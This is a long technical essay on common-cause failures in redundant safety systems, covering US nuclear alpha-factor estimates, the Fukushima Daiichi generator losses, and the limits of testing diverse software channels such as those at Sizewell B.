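Between 2006 and 2020, US diesel generators had the equivalent of 145.4 single failures to start and one event in which both generators of a pair failed. From these records alone, the estimate of α₂, the fraction of failure events that involve both generators, is 1/146.4, or 0.0068. Adding the prior raises it to 1.469/169.3, or 0.0087. The prior has little effect because it has the weight of only about 23 events. But the prior also uses data from 2006 to 2015, so events from those years are counted twice, in the prior and as new evidence.

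With fewer events, most of the estimate can come from the prior. For generators that started but failed soon after taking up their load, analysts weighted two partial events as a total of 0.17 of a double failure. The records alone give α₂ = 0.001, but the published method gives 0.0032. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) describes a more extreme case. Only five US pressurised-water reactors have more than one turbine-driven pump for auxiliary feedwater, the backup water supply for the steam generators. These pumps had no common-cause failures from 2006 to 2020 and at most one single failure, so their published parameters are almost identical to the prior, which is an average for other equipment.

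The same difficulty affects larger groups. Rowlands and El-Shanawany give an example of 14 events in groups of four components. Eleven events involved one component, two involved two components, one involved three, and none involved all four. Using a prior that treats every combination of alpha factors as equally likely, they estimate α₄ as 1/18, or about 6%, despite having no such event in the data. The estimate is reasonable because 14 events are far too few to justify an estimate of zero, but the 6% figure comes mostly from the chosen prior.

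### What the US figures are now

The latest published figures for pumps and generators use failure records from 2006 to 2020 and the generic prior. The pump figure is from Ma and colleagues' 2026 paper, and the generator figures are from Degonish.

| Component and failure | α₂ for a pair |
|---|---|
| Motor-driven pump fails to start | 0.0107 |
| Diesel generator fails to start | 0.0087 |
| Diesel generator fails soon after taking up load | 0.0032 |
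| Diesel generator fails later while running | 0.0091 |

About one failure event in a hundred therefore disables both members of a pair, but these shared failures account for most of the risk of losing both. Degonish uses a probability of 0.00222 that a diesel generator fails to start. Two independent generators would both fail with probability 4.9 × 10⁻⁶. Including shared causes raises this to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, five times as high. Losing both generators is still about 90 times less likely than losing a single one, even though the two may be the same model. A second copy of a program gives far less protection if both copies receive the same inputs.

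By these figures, after one generator fails, the chance that its partner would fail too rises from about 0.2% to 1.1%. Plants routinely test the partner after such a failure, and it nearly always works. The NRC's handbook does not let analysts reduce the risk estimate because of a successful test, though operators often argue that one rules out a common-cause failure. The test would usually succeed even if the original mistake could have spread to the second generator, and the assessment is meant to include the small chance that it had.

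The generic prior fits some equipment badly. *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Zhang, Atwood and Ma, 2023) provides separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and everything else. According to a 2026 paper by Ma and colleagues, these priors lower the final estimates for pumps and generators by about 10–70% and roughly double those for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water. Estimates for valves range from 20% lower to twice as high. The NRC already recommends the new figures wherever common-cause failure contributes much to the result, and INL planned to use the new priors in a 2026 update covering 2011 to 2025.

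That update has less data than earlier ones because recorded common-cause failures have become much rarer. An event is "complete" if every component in the group failed.

| Period | Common-cause events per year | Complete events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 32.8 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

The decline is good for safety, but it does not show that components have become more independent. An alpha factor is the proportion of failure events that involve several components, and single failures may have become rarer too. The decline also means that the priors will have more influence on future estimates, and Ma and colleagues think INL may need a new method.

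### Should the cause of a failure change the estimate?

After a failure at a plant, the NRC assesses how much risk the operator's mistake added. Ordinary alpha factors combine failures from all causes, and some in the industry consider this unfair. They argue that if bad weather caused the failure, the estimate should not include failures from design errors or maintenance mistakes. In response, INL developed causal alpha factors, which use the same formula but count only the failures from one group of causes.

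For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the ordinary α₂ is 0.0107. The causal values are 0.0152 for design, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0347 for the environment. All three exceed the ordinary value because it is an average weighted by the number of failures in each group, and the other two groups, internal component faults and miscellaneous causes, lower it. A failure with an environmental cause is apparently more than three times as likely to disable both pumps as the average failure.

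Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, doubt that the data can support such distinctions. They work for EPRI, an electricity industry research institute, and Westinghouse, a reactor builder. The database allows only one cause per event, but many failures have several. In one example, maintenance workers leave a pump's control cabinet badly sealed, a steam pipe then leaks, and the high humidity makes the pump fail. The analyst could call this an environmental failure or a human one. Wishart and colleagues also found events where the common-cause record listed a different cause from the records of the individual failures.

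Splitting a small number of events into five groups also makes the estimates very uncertain. Analysts measure this uncertainty with an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. About a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would discard any estimate with an error factor above 20. The NRC's handbook also advises against using causal alpha factors in most assessments, partly because the groups of causes don't match the kinds of mistakes it assesses.

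Another proposal from Wishart and colleagues would change the ordinary estimates too. From 2006 to 2020, extreme environmental stress, such as debris clogging a cooling-water intake, caused 21 common-cause failures and about 64 single ones. Its α₂ is 0.219, ten times the generic average. They argue that analysts should treat these failures as consequences of the conditions that caused them, as they already do with fires and earthquakes, rather than as random failures that could follow any accident. Their reason is that the same conditions also disrupt the plant. This change would lower the alpha factors but not necessarily the total risk, because the same failures would appear elsewhere in the fault tree.

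### Equipment that is not alike

All these estimates depend on how analysts group components. The NRC describes a common-cause group as components, usually similar ones, with a high potential to fail from the same cause. In practice, most of its groups contain only equipment that does the same job in the same system at one reactor. INL's analysts code failures the same way, so there are few data for other groupings. According to the handbook, analysts have no guidance on when a coupling factor, such as a shared manufacturer or maintenance schedule, is strong enough to put two components in one group.

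Diesel generators from different manufacturers usually belong in one common-cause group, because INL combines their failure records and treats them as equally reliable. The NRC accepts that this may overstate their dependence if the designs are very different. Many plants also have an alternative generator for a station blackout, when the grid and the emergency generators have all failed. If it is different enough to need its own reliability data, analysts normally leave it out of the group, because the alpha factor formulas require every member to have the same failure probability. The fault tree then treats it as independent of the other generators.

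The handbook calls this approach "nonconservative", meaning it may understate the risk, because the two types probably still share some maintenance practices and environmental conditions. Suppose that two emergency generators fail together with probability 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, and that the blackout generator fails 1% of the time. If these failures are independent, all three generators fail with probability 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. If 5% of the situations that disable the first two also disable the third, the probability is about six times as high. Nobody has measured this percentage, and the standard models set it to zero.

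Diverse equipment has failed together in at least one case. Many pressurised-water reactors have some auxiliary feedwater pumps driven by electric motors and others driven by steam turbines, so that a loss of electricity cannot stop them all. But the pumping parts can be similar in both kinds. In 1998, the packing that seals the pumps failed in both kinds at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. Some of the NRC's models included this type of shared failure, which could greatly reduce the calculated benefit of having two kinds of pump.

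The handbook now recommends leaving this kind of failure out of the calculation. The database has no similar event affecting diverse pumps between 2006 and 2020, and the NRC considers that an estimate from so little evidence would add too much uncertainty to be useful. Analysts are supposed to mention the possibility as an uncertainty instead. This is reasonable for one event, but it means a known way for diverse pumps to fail together normally adds nothing to the calculated risk.

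Similar valves, circuit breakers and fans also appear in systems with different jobs. The NRC does not model common-cause failures between such systems, because the groups would become too large for the formulas and the database does not link the failures. It calls this omission nonconservative too, and asks analysts to consider these failures separately when they find a problem with a type of component that several systems use.

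The NRC's handbook does include a number for similar equipment at neighbouring reactors. Analysts multiply the parameters for shared failures by 0.1 until INL has made better estimates. Previously, where a site could connect one reactor's emergency generators to another reactor, the models applied the ordinary alpha factors to all the generators on the site. The NRC introduced the multiplier because its staff reviewed 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021 and found that only about 10% involved similar components at more than one reactor. The NRC believes that 0.1 is high enough for most components, but its staff had to infer the links between reactors by comparing separate reports, so they may have missed some.

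A low risk estimate for a plant with diverse safeguards is therefore not evidence that those safeguards fail independently, because the estimate may be low as a result of leaving out their dependence. The databases also can't be used to measure how much diversity reduces shared failures, because they lack comparable records for similar and dissimilar pairs of safeguards.

British analysts quantify the benefit of diversity mainly by judgement. For the UK's gas-cooled reactors, they have estimated beta factors with the Unified Partial Method, which scores a system on eight features, including redundancy and diversity, physical separation and safety culture. A more diverse system receives a lower beta factor. Rowlands and El-Shanawany report that the weights came from an analysis of electrical systems and discussions with engineers, and have little connection with operating experience. One study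 they cite found that the method gave significantly higher common-cause probabilities than the multiple Greek letter model applied to plant data. This suggests that the method may be cautious overall, but it doesn't show whether the method gives diversity the right amount of credit.

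## What makes components fail together, and the defences against it

Alpha factors measure how often components have failed together. To prevent such failures, engineers also need to know why they happen. Nuclear analysts distinguish the root cause, which makes a component fail, from the coupling factor, which exposes other components to the same cause. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a common-cause failure as the result of the two acting together.

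Suppose a plant has two relief valves, which should open if the pressure gets too high. The calibration procedure gives the wrong pressure setting, and a technician follows it on both valves, so neither opens when it should. The wrong setting is the root cause, and the coupling factor is the use of one procedure for both valves. Correcting the setting would prevent both failures. Writing a separate procedure for each valve would not make mistakes any rarer, but a mistake would then affect only one valve, unless both procedures contained it.

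### Better components and weaker coupling

More reliable components fail together less often, but the fraction of their failures that is shared (the beta factor) does not necessarily fall. Suppose valve A fails 100 times across many plants, and in 10 of those cases its partner fails from the same cause. The table compares three possible improvements.

| Change | A fails alone | Both fail from one cause | Shared fraction of A's failures |
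|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Halve every cause of failure | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| Halve only the causes that affect one valve | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| Stop half the shared causes from reaching both valves | 95 | 5 | 5% |

A more durable spring, an example of the second improvement, makes each valve more reliable, but the shared failures remain and become a larger part of the total. The last row assumes that each valve still fails as often as before, as it would if two separately written procedures were each as error-prone as the original. Shared failures fall by half, as they do when every cause becomes half as common, but neither valve is more reliable. A low shared fraction is therefore a poor goal by itself, because an engineer could also lower it by making the valves wear out faster.

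Components often share some coupling factors but not others. Shorthill and colleagues give the example of three components that all depend on the same procedures, while only two are in the same place. The ordinary beta factor model treats all three alike. In 2012, Kančev and Čepin proposed a modified version that gives each coupling factor its own beta.

Suppose three components each fail with probability 10⁻³, and two of them share a room. Procedures common to all three cause 5% of each component's failures, and conditions in the room cause another 5% of the failures of the two components there. The probability that all three fail together is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from the procedures. If the third component were in the same room, the probability would be about 10⁻⁴. Putting it elsewhere halves the risk, but moving it further away would not reduce the risk any more, because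 distance does not change the procedures.

### Matching defences to coupling factors

Shorthill and colleagues list six coupling factors from US nuclear guidance: design, hardware, function, installation, maintenance and environmental conditions. Components of the same design share its flaws, and components from the same production batch may share a manufacturing defect. The usual defence is to buy a different model from a different maker. This works only to the extent that the equipment differs. At the Sequoyah plant, the motor-driven and steam-driven pumps had similar packing, which failed in both.

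Components with the same function tend to run for the same number of hours, under the same pressures and demands, even if they come from different makers. Engineers can vary how they operate the components, for example by running one pump more than the other so that they do not wear out together, or they can use a different physical method to do the same job.

A crew that misreads a drawing may install every pump incorrectly, and a technician with a badly calibrated gauge may set every valve wrong. Using different staff makes one person's mistake less likely to affect every component. It helps less if the mistake is in the drawing or the procedure, since a second technician will probably follow the same instructions.

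Staggered maintenance gives people time to find a mistake before they repeat it. If technicians service one pump in March and the other in April, a test in between may reveal a mistake made on the first. If such tests catch half of these mistakes, and the staff correct the procedure each time, staggering prevents half of the joint failures that the mistakes would cause. It doesn't prevent joint failures from mistakes that would show up only in a real emergency.

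Components in the same room are exposed to the same heat, dust, humidity and floods. These conditions are especially likely to disable several components at once, as Wishart and colleagues found for extreme environmental stress. Engineers defend against them by spacing components apart, putting walls between them and raising them.

A cause-defence matrix lists causes of failure against the defences that might stop them from spreading. This small one is only an example, and an engineer would have to check each entry for a particular plant.

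| Cause | Physical separation | Staggered maintenance | Different staff | Different equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in one pump design | No | No | No | Yes |
| Installation mistake by one crew | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Wrong figure in a calibration procedure | No | If a test reveals it in time | If they question the figure | If it needs another procedure |
| Loss of a shared cooling-water supply | No | No | No | If it does not need the water |
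| Flood in the pump room | Yes | No | No | If it works under water |

No defence in the table protects against every cause, so plants need several. Adding more of a defence they already have may do little, as with the third component in the earlier example.

The matrix also makes the links look simpler than they are. US analysts have sorted 434 common-cause failures from 1997 to 2020 by 16 causes and 11 coupling factors. Wishart and colleagues point out that most causes spread through several coupling factors, and that each coupling factor can spread several causes. Blocking the coupling factor involved in a past failure may therefore leave the same cause able to spread through others.

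### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the east coast of Japan. Units 1, 2 and 3 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant were running, and its other three reactors were shut down for refuelling and maintenance. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) 2015 accident report describes how the plant lost most of its emergency power.

The running reactors shut down automatically when sensors detected the shaking. Their fuel continued to produce heat and still needed cooling. Most of the cooling systems needed electricity, either to run or to be controlled. The earthquake had damaged the power lines and switching equipment that connected the plant to the grid, but emergency diesel generators started automatically and restored power to all six units.

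The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake and rose 4–5 metres. The seawalls, designed for a tsunami of up to 5.5 metres, kept it out. About ten minutes later, a second wave reached 14–15 metres and flooded the site.

The plant had thirteen emergency diesel generators, two for each unit and an extra one for Unit 6. Ten were cooled by seawater from pumps that stood in the open on the shore. The wave wrecked the pumps, so these generators could not have kept running even if they had stayed dry. The other three, at Units 2, 4 and 6, were air-cooled.

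Only one of the three air-cooled generators kept supplying power. Those for Units 2 and 4 were on the ground floor of a shared building and seem to have escaped damage, but the switchgear and panels that connected them to the reactors were in the basement, which flooded. Unit 6's air-cooled generator was in a separate building on higher ground, and the water did not disable it or its connections.

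Air cooling removed one coupling factor, the dependence on seawater pumps, but not another, the low position of the electrical equipment. The surviving generator avoided both. Two other air-cooled generators were of no use during the flood, so the survival of this one is evidence for separation at least as much as for diversity.

Units 1 to 5 had now lost all alternating current, which runs large equipment such as pumps. Batteries supplied direct current for instruments and controls, but flooding also disabled this supply at Units 1, 2 and 4 within about 15 minutes. Operators there could not read the reactors' pressure or water level and had no procedure for losing both kinds of power.

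The plant also had cooling systems that did not rely on electric pumps. In Unit 1, steam could flow to a condenser in a tank of cold water, and the condensed water could return to the reactor by gravity. Operators had stopped this system just before the tsunami because it was cooling the reactor too quickly. When they later tried to restart it by opening the outer valves, it did not work. The IAEA takes this to mean that the inner valves were closed, because they were designed to close if they lost control power. The cooling method was different, but its valves depended on the same electrical equipment as everything else.

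Unit 2's backup cooling used steam from the reactor to turn a pump. It was still working about 11 hours after the operators lost their instruments, although they could not confirm this until a team reached the equipment. This different method gave the operators more time, but the fuel in Unit 2 eventually melted, as it did in Units 1 and 3.

Unit 5 survived with the help of power from Unit 6. Nearly a decade earlier, engineers had installed lines that let Units 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6 share power in pairs. About 16.5 hours after the blackout began, workers used one of these lines to connect Unit 5 to Unit 6's surviving generator. The damaged units had no such line to Unit 6, so they could not use its generator in the same way. A connection between reactors can spread a fault, but this one let a working safeguard help a second reactor.

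The NRA, Japan's nuclear regulator, later concluded that flooding had caused one of Unit 1's two emergency power supplies to fail. That supply's switchgear lost voltage before the other's did, which the NRA found consistent with flooding because the water could reach that switchgear more easily.

Twelve of the thirteen generators were unavailable within minutes of each other. If twelve generators each failed independently with probability 0.00222, the recent US figure for failing to start, the probability of all twelve failing would be about 10⁻³². That number is useless for a site where one wave can reach almost all of them. Analysts need the probability of such a wave, which they have to estimate from the history of earthquakes and tsunamis rather than from generator records. Wishart and colleagues follow the same reasoning when they propose treating failures from extreme conditions as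 consequences of those conditions.

### Digital protection systems

Separate rooms and separate power supplies give little protection against a software fault. Redundant channels that run identical software have the same defects, so they can fail together if the trigger, the set of conditions that activates a defect, reaches all of them. Shorthill and colleagues note that different inputs or maintenance schedules can sometimes keep a trigger from reaching every channel. For example, if staff have shut down half of a system for maintenance, a trigger can affect only the half that is running.

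The NRC set its policy on digital common-cause failure in 1993. An applicant must assume that a shared fault disables the digital system during each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and show that the plant can cope. The applicant may use realistic assumptions for this instead of the pessimistic ones usual in safety analysis. If the shared fault could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different means of achieving the same protection, and the applicant must explain why the fault is unlikely to disable that too. The backup can be ordinary equipment of good quality. The policy also calls for control-room displays and manual controls that do not depend on the digital system.

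In 2023 the NRC widened the policy so that applicants can use risk assessment to justify other ways of dealing with a shared fault instead of adding a diverse backup. This could save money where the backup would make little difference. But a risk assessment needs a probability for the shared fault, and Shorthill and colleagues emphasize that there is little operating data to estimate it from.

Their own method relies on judgement. It adapts a scoring system for hardware, similar to Britain's Unified Partial Method, that gives a beta factor of at most 0.3. They raise the maximum to 0.999 for software, because nearly every software failure could affect all of a set of identical channels. They also give more weight to diversity, and they score similarity of inputs instead of physical separation.

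The formula for combining the scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. An older method gives each of 19 defences a score between 0 and 1, where a low score means a strong defence, and multiplies the scores together. If 18 defences are almost worthless and score 0.99, and one scores 0.1, the beta factor is only 0.083. Shorthill and colleagues object that one good defence should not outweigh 18 bad ones, so their formula adds the scores instead. Their formula seems more plausible, but it cannot replace failure data.

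Britain's nuclear regulator was cautious about the digital protection system at Sizewell B. Littlewood and colleagues report that the regulator accepted a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ instead of the target of 10⁻⁴, after a study showed that the risk would still be tolerable. The plant also has a second protection system that uses no software.

### Why engineers often prefer functional diversity

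Two programs written for the same function usually implement the same requirements. If those requirements are wrong or incomplete, separate teams may both follow them exactly and produce programs that fail together.

Requirements faults are also difficult to remove by testing. Bishop describes an early German experiment in which three teams wrote a reactor shutdown program. Of the 104 faults found, 12 came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only 2 of the 12 specification faults, which left 18 faults, 10 of them from the specification. Perhaps this is because test writers rely on the same document as the programmers.

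Functional diversity gives each channel different requirements. If one channel responds to pressure and the other to temperature, a mistake in the pressure limit will not affect the temperature channel. The two also read different sensors, so even if both programs contain a similar fault, the readings that trigger it in one may not trigger it in the other.

*A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) bases this preference on where dangerous mistakes are likely to arise. It distinguishes mistakes in a system's basic design, mistakes in writing the code, and defects in the compilers, processors and operating systems the code relies on. Many engineers believe that existing methods deal fairly well with coding mistakes, so the greatest remaining danger is in the requirements and the main algorithms. Different designs also tend to lead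 to different code, which may keep the versions from triggering the same compiler fault. Rewriting a program in another language does not bring the reverse benefit, because the requirements stay the same.

The structure of a task can also make failures coincide, as Bishop found when he analysed two reactor protection programs from the Project on Diverse Software. Suppose a program must raise an alarm if any of several conditions is true. If it gets one condition wrong, the mistake affects the output only when all the others are false, because any other true condition would set off the alarm anyway.

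Suppose that two programs each miscalculate one condition 1% of the time, independently, and that all the other conditions are false on 10% of demands. A miscalculation causes a failure only when the other conditions are all false, so each program fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. But the demands that expose one program's mistake also expose the other's, so both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵. This is ten times the product of their failure probabilities, although the mistakes are independent. In general, if the other conditions are all false with probability P₀, the programs fail together 1/P₀ times as often as the multiplication rule predicts.

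Knight and Leveson's anti-missile task contains many conditions of this kind. Bishop calculates that they could make coincident failures ten or even a hundred times more common, so the experiment may be close to a worst case for this effect. The effect cannot fully explain dependence, because the NASA programs also failed together, even though their conditions were much less able to hide errors in one another. Still, a second program for the same alarm would have the same pattern of conditions, while a channel based on a different measurement might not.

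Littlewood and Strigini warn that high-level differences, such as functional diversity, may be more expensive and harder to apply correctly than low-level ones. For example, if an accident raises the pressure long before the temperature, the temperature channel may respond too late to help. Designers therefore have to check that both channels can handle each accident for which they want two layers of protection.

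No statistics show how much functional diversity reduces joint failures compared with a second program. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that experiments could settle this, because a result from one system might not apply to another with different staff, requirements and budget. The case for functional diversity therefore rests on an engineering argument about which mistakes survive testing. Littlewood and Strigini consider separate development teams the most basic step, and suggest adding any other differences that are cheap and have no obvious drawbacks.

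### Airbus and Boeing

Aircraft makers have less room for functional diversity, because a plane cannot reach safety by shutting down its controls. Airbus gave the A320 two types of flight-control computer from different suppliers. Each computer has one channel that issues commands and another that checks them, and the two channels run different software. If the channels disagree, the computer disconnects and another takes over.

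Boeing's 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three different types of processor. Boeing used different compilers for the processors but wrote the program only once. This protects against defects in the processors and compilers, but a mistake in the program or its requirements would affect every copy. Boeing rejected separate programming teams because it feared they would hamper communication about the requirements.

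Experiments partly support that concern. In the NASA experiment, each team asked an average of 150 questions about the specification. Separated teams have to send such questions through a coordinator, who can easily become overloaded. In the UCLA flight-control experiment, Bishop found only two shared faults that involved the specification. Both were failures of communication, one caused by illegible text and the other by a failure to act on a change to the specification.

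However, a good procedure can reduce the problem. The next experiment in the same series, by the University of Iowa and the avionics company Rockwell, used an improved procedure for sending questions and corrections. Its teams asked only 11 questions each on average, and no specification faults remained after acceptance testing. Boeing was probably right that requirements deserve the most attention, but these results suggest that separate teams can handle them well. We don't know whether one team working alone would have done even better, because none of the experiments tested that.

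Service records can't settle the disagreement either. Airworthiness rules require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the whole operating life of an aircraft type, which engineers usually interpret as a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Littlewood and colleagues cite a 1996 analysis of US aviation records, which estimated software failure rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ per hour for avionics systems whose failures had led the regulator to order corrections. Systems with no such failures presumably did better, but the records could not show how much better.

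These low rates show that software can be very reliable over long use, but not how much of that reliability came from diversity, since aircraft types also differ in their requirements, testing, pilots' procedures and mechanical backups. No one could have known the rates before the aircraft entered service. Even 100 million flight hours without a catastrophic software failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Showing that it was below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure.

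## Whether independence can be shown before a system is used

A developer who needs a safety figure before a system is used has no service records yet and can rely only on tests and analysis. Tests can demonstrate a moderately low probability of failure on demand (pfd). At very low failure rates, however, showing by tests that two safeguards fail independently takes about as long as testing the whole system. A developer can partly avoid this problem when one of the safeguards is very simple.

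### What direct testing costs

Suppose a system has pfd p and testers give it n demands chosen at random. It handles all of them correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that p is below 10⁻³, the testers need enough demands that a system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ would have at most a 1% chance of passing:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,603.

For any small pfd the number is about 4.6 divided by p.

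| Pfd to demonstrate | Failure-free demands needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,600 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion |

According to Littlewood and colleagues, the software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B went through a test of the size needed for 10⁻⁴. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe preparations to run the tests on a representative set of the real equipment, connected to a test rig that Rolls-Royce and Associates had developed.

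The calculation allows no failures. If the system fails and programmers repair it, the cautious course is to treat the repaired version as a new program and start counting again, because a bad repair can add a fault worse than the one it removes.

The test demands must also occur in the same proportions as real ones. Suppose a program fails on 1% of start-up demands and on nothing else. If start-ups make up 10% of real demands, its pfd in use is 0.001, and it has only a 1% chance of passing 4,603 representative tests. But if start-ups make up 1% of the tests, the program fails one test in 10,000 on average and has a 63% chance of passing all 4,603.

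Testers also need a reliable way to tell right responses from wrong ones, which software engineers call an oracle. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that fast computers have made very long tests practical, so doubts about the oracle and the test equipment now matter more than the number of tests.

The targets for complete protection systems are much lower than the target for Sizewell B's primary protection system alone. Sizewell B's protection as a whole needed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁷, and the UK EPR, a later reactor design proposed for Britain, needed 10⁻⁹. If two channels with pfds of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ failed independently, about 50,000 tests in total could support a figure near 10⁻⁷ for the pair. Without assuming independence, engineers would have to run the pair together on 46 million demands to support the same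 figure.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence where aircraft software needs it most. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider systems that may fail with a probability of only 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a flight of one to ten hours. The argument has five steps:

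1. Nobody can test such a system directly. If it has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in ten hours, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.
2. Extrapolating from the progress of debugging saves too little time. For one program whose failure rate fell steadily as programmers removed faults, Butler and Finelli estimate that 17 faults would have to go. Finding the last one would take about 42 years, even if the program handled only one input a minute in use and testers ran it a thousand times faster.
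3. Voting could supply the missing reliability if the versions failed independently. Three versions that each fail on one run in a million, and run once a second, would together fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If their failures overlapped as much as possible, the figure would be about 0.005.
4. Confirming independence means confirming that joint failures are rare enough. The system fails whenever any two versions fail together, so its failure rate is at least as high as that of any pair. If the system's rate must be below 10⁻⁹ per hour, every pair's joint rate must be too, and measuring a rate that low takes as long as testing the whole system.
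5. A formula that predicts the amount of dependence would not avoid the problem. Researchers could fit it only to programs that fail fairly often, and checking that it still held for programs that almost never fail would take even more testing.

An engineer who gives a very low failure rate for such a system has therefore assumed how its versions' failures are related. Butler and Finelli illustrate the danger with versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, any two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If coincident failures actually occurred once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing none, and the testers might take their absence as proof of independence.

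Experiments like Knight and Leveson's could reject independence because their programs failed often enough to provide data. An experiment with much more reliable programs would probably produce no coincident failures, which would be consistent with either independence or strong dependence. This possibility doesn't show that very reliable programs fail together. It also matters less for modest targets, since engineers who need a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ can test the pair on 46,000 demands without having to establish whether the two programs fail independently.

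Littlewood and Strigini had reached a similar conclusion in a 1993 paper. They report that some engineers concluded from it that probabilities should not be applied to design faults at all, while others cited it to defend aviation's practice of certifying software by how developers built it, without demonstrating a failure rate. They reject both positions and think that if the evidence supports only limited confidence in a system, regulators and the public should know that before it enters service. They also say that the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and deny having fixed it at a value such as 10⁻⁴, as later papers often claimed they had.

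Butler and Finelli left open the possibility that someone might find a formula for the system's failure probability in which the terms for joint failures drop out or are multiplied by something small. The formula's other terms would have to be measurable with a moderate amount of testing.

### A backup simple enough to have no faults

A formula of this kind came out of the assessment of Sizewell B. The primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. Either system can shut the reactor down. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, ask what follows if the secondary system may be perfect, meaning that it would never fail dangerously, however long it was used.

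Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does. The system then fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

system pfd ≤ (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect).

The rule against multiplying two pfds does not apply here, because it addresses the possibility that the same demands may be hard for both channels. Whether B has a dangerous fault does not depend on the demand, although a hard demand can reveal one. The probability that B is imperfect is therefore the same for every demand, so its covariance with channel A's difficulty function is zero.

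Suppose A has a pfd of 10⁻³. If B is known to have a pfd of 10⁻², multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁵, but B might fail on every demand that A fails on, which would leave the pair's pfd at 10⁻³. If instead B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, then in the worst case there is a 1% chance that the pair's pfd is 10⁻³ and a 99% chance that it is zero, which averages 10⁻⁵. This average describes what the engineers know before the plant operates. In any particular plant, the pair either never fails or may be no better than A alone.

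Ordinary testing cannot establish perfection, so the case for it must rest mainly on simplicity and analysis, such as a computer-checked proof that the program meets its specification. Even a valid proof leaves some doubt, because the specification may be wrong. One dangerous failure in the final tests would disprove the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say the channel would then have to be replaced entirely. They consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but concede that nobody has experience of estimating them. The most useful evidence would be a record of how often properties that engineers have proved turn out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting it.

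The backup may also shut the reactor down when nothing is wrong. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…* to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose pfd may be extremely small rather than exactly zero.

### When both numbers are uncertain

The product rule assumes that the assessor knows A's probability of failure on demand (pfd) and the probability that B is imperfect. In practice both are estimates, and whatever makes one wrong may also affect the other.

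Suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineers misunderstood what the plant needs. If they understood it, A's pfd is 10⁻⁴ and B has a 10⁻³ chance of being imperfect. If they didn't, the figures are 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. The average for A is about 0.0011 and the average for B is about 0.011, so their product is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the average of the product is

0.9 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ + 0.1 × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ ≈ 10⁻⁴,

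which is more than eight times as high. The mathematics is the same as in the Eckhardt–Lee model, except that the variation is between possible states of the world instead of between demands.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term, C, for the probability of a mistake common to both channels. They assume that such a mistake would make the system fail every time, and that no other reason connects the two estimates. The bound becomes

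C + (1 − C) × (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect).

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻² for B, which gives a system pfd of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers could reduce both A and B to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵. C limits the result, as shared causes do in the beta factor model, and its value is a judgement. The recommended limit in British nuclear assessments is 10⁻⁵, however good the evidence looks. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, similarly found that the reliability claimed for Sizewell B's two systems depended on the rates assessors had assigned to shared failures, not on random failures.

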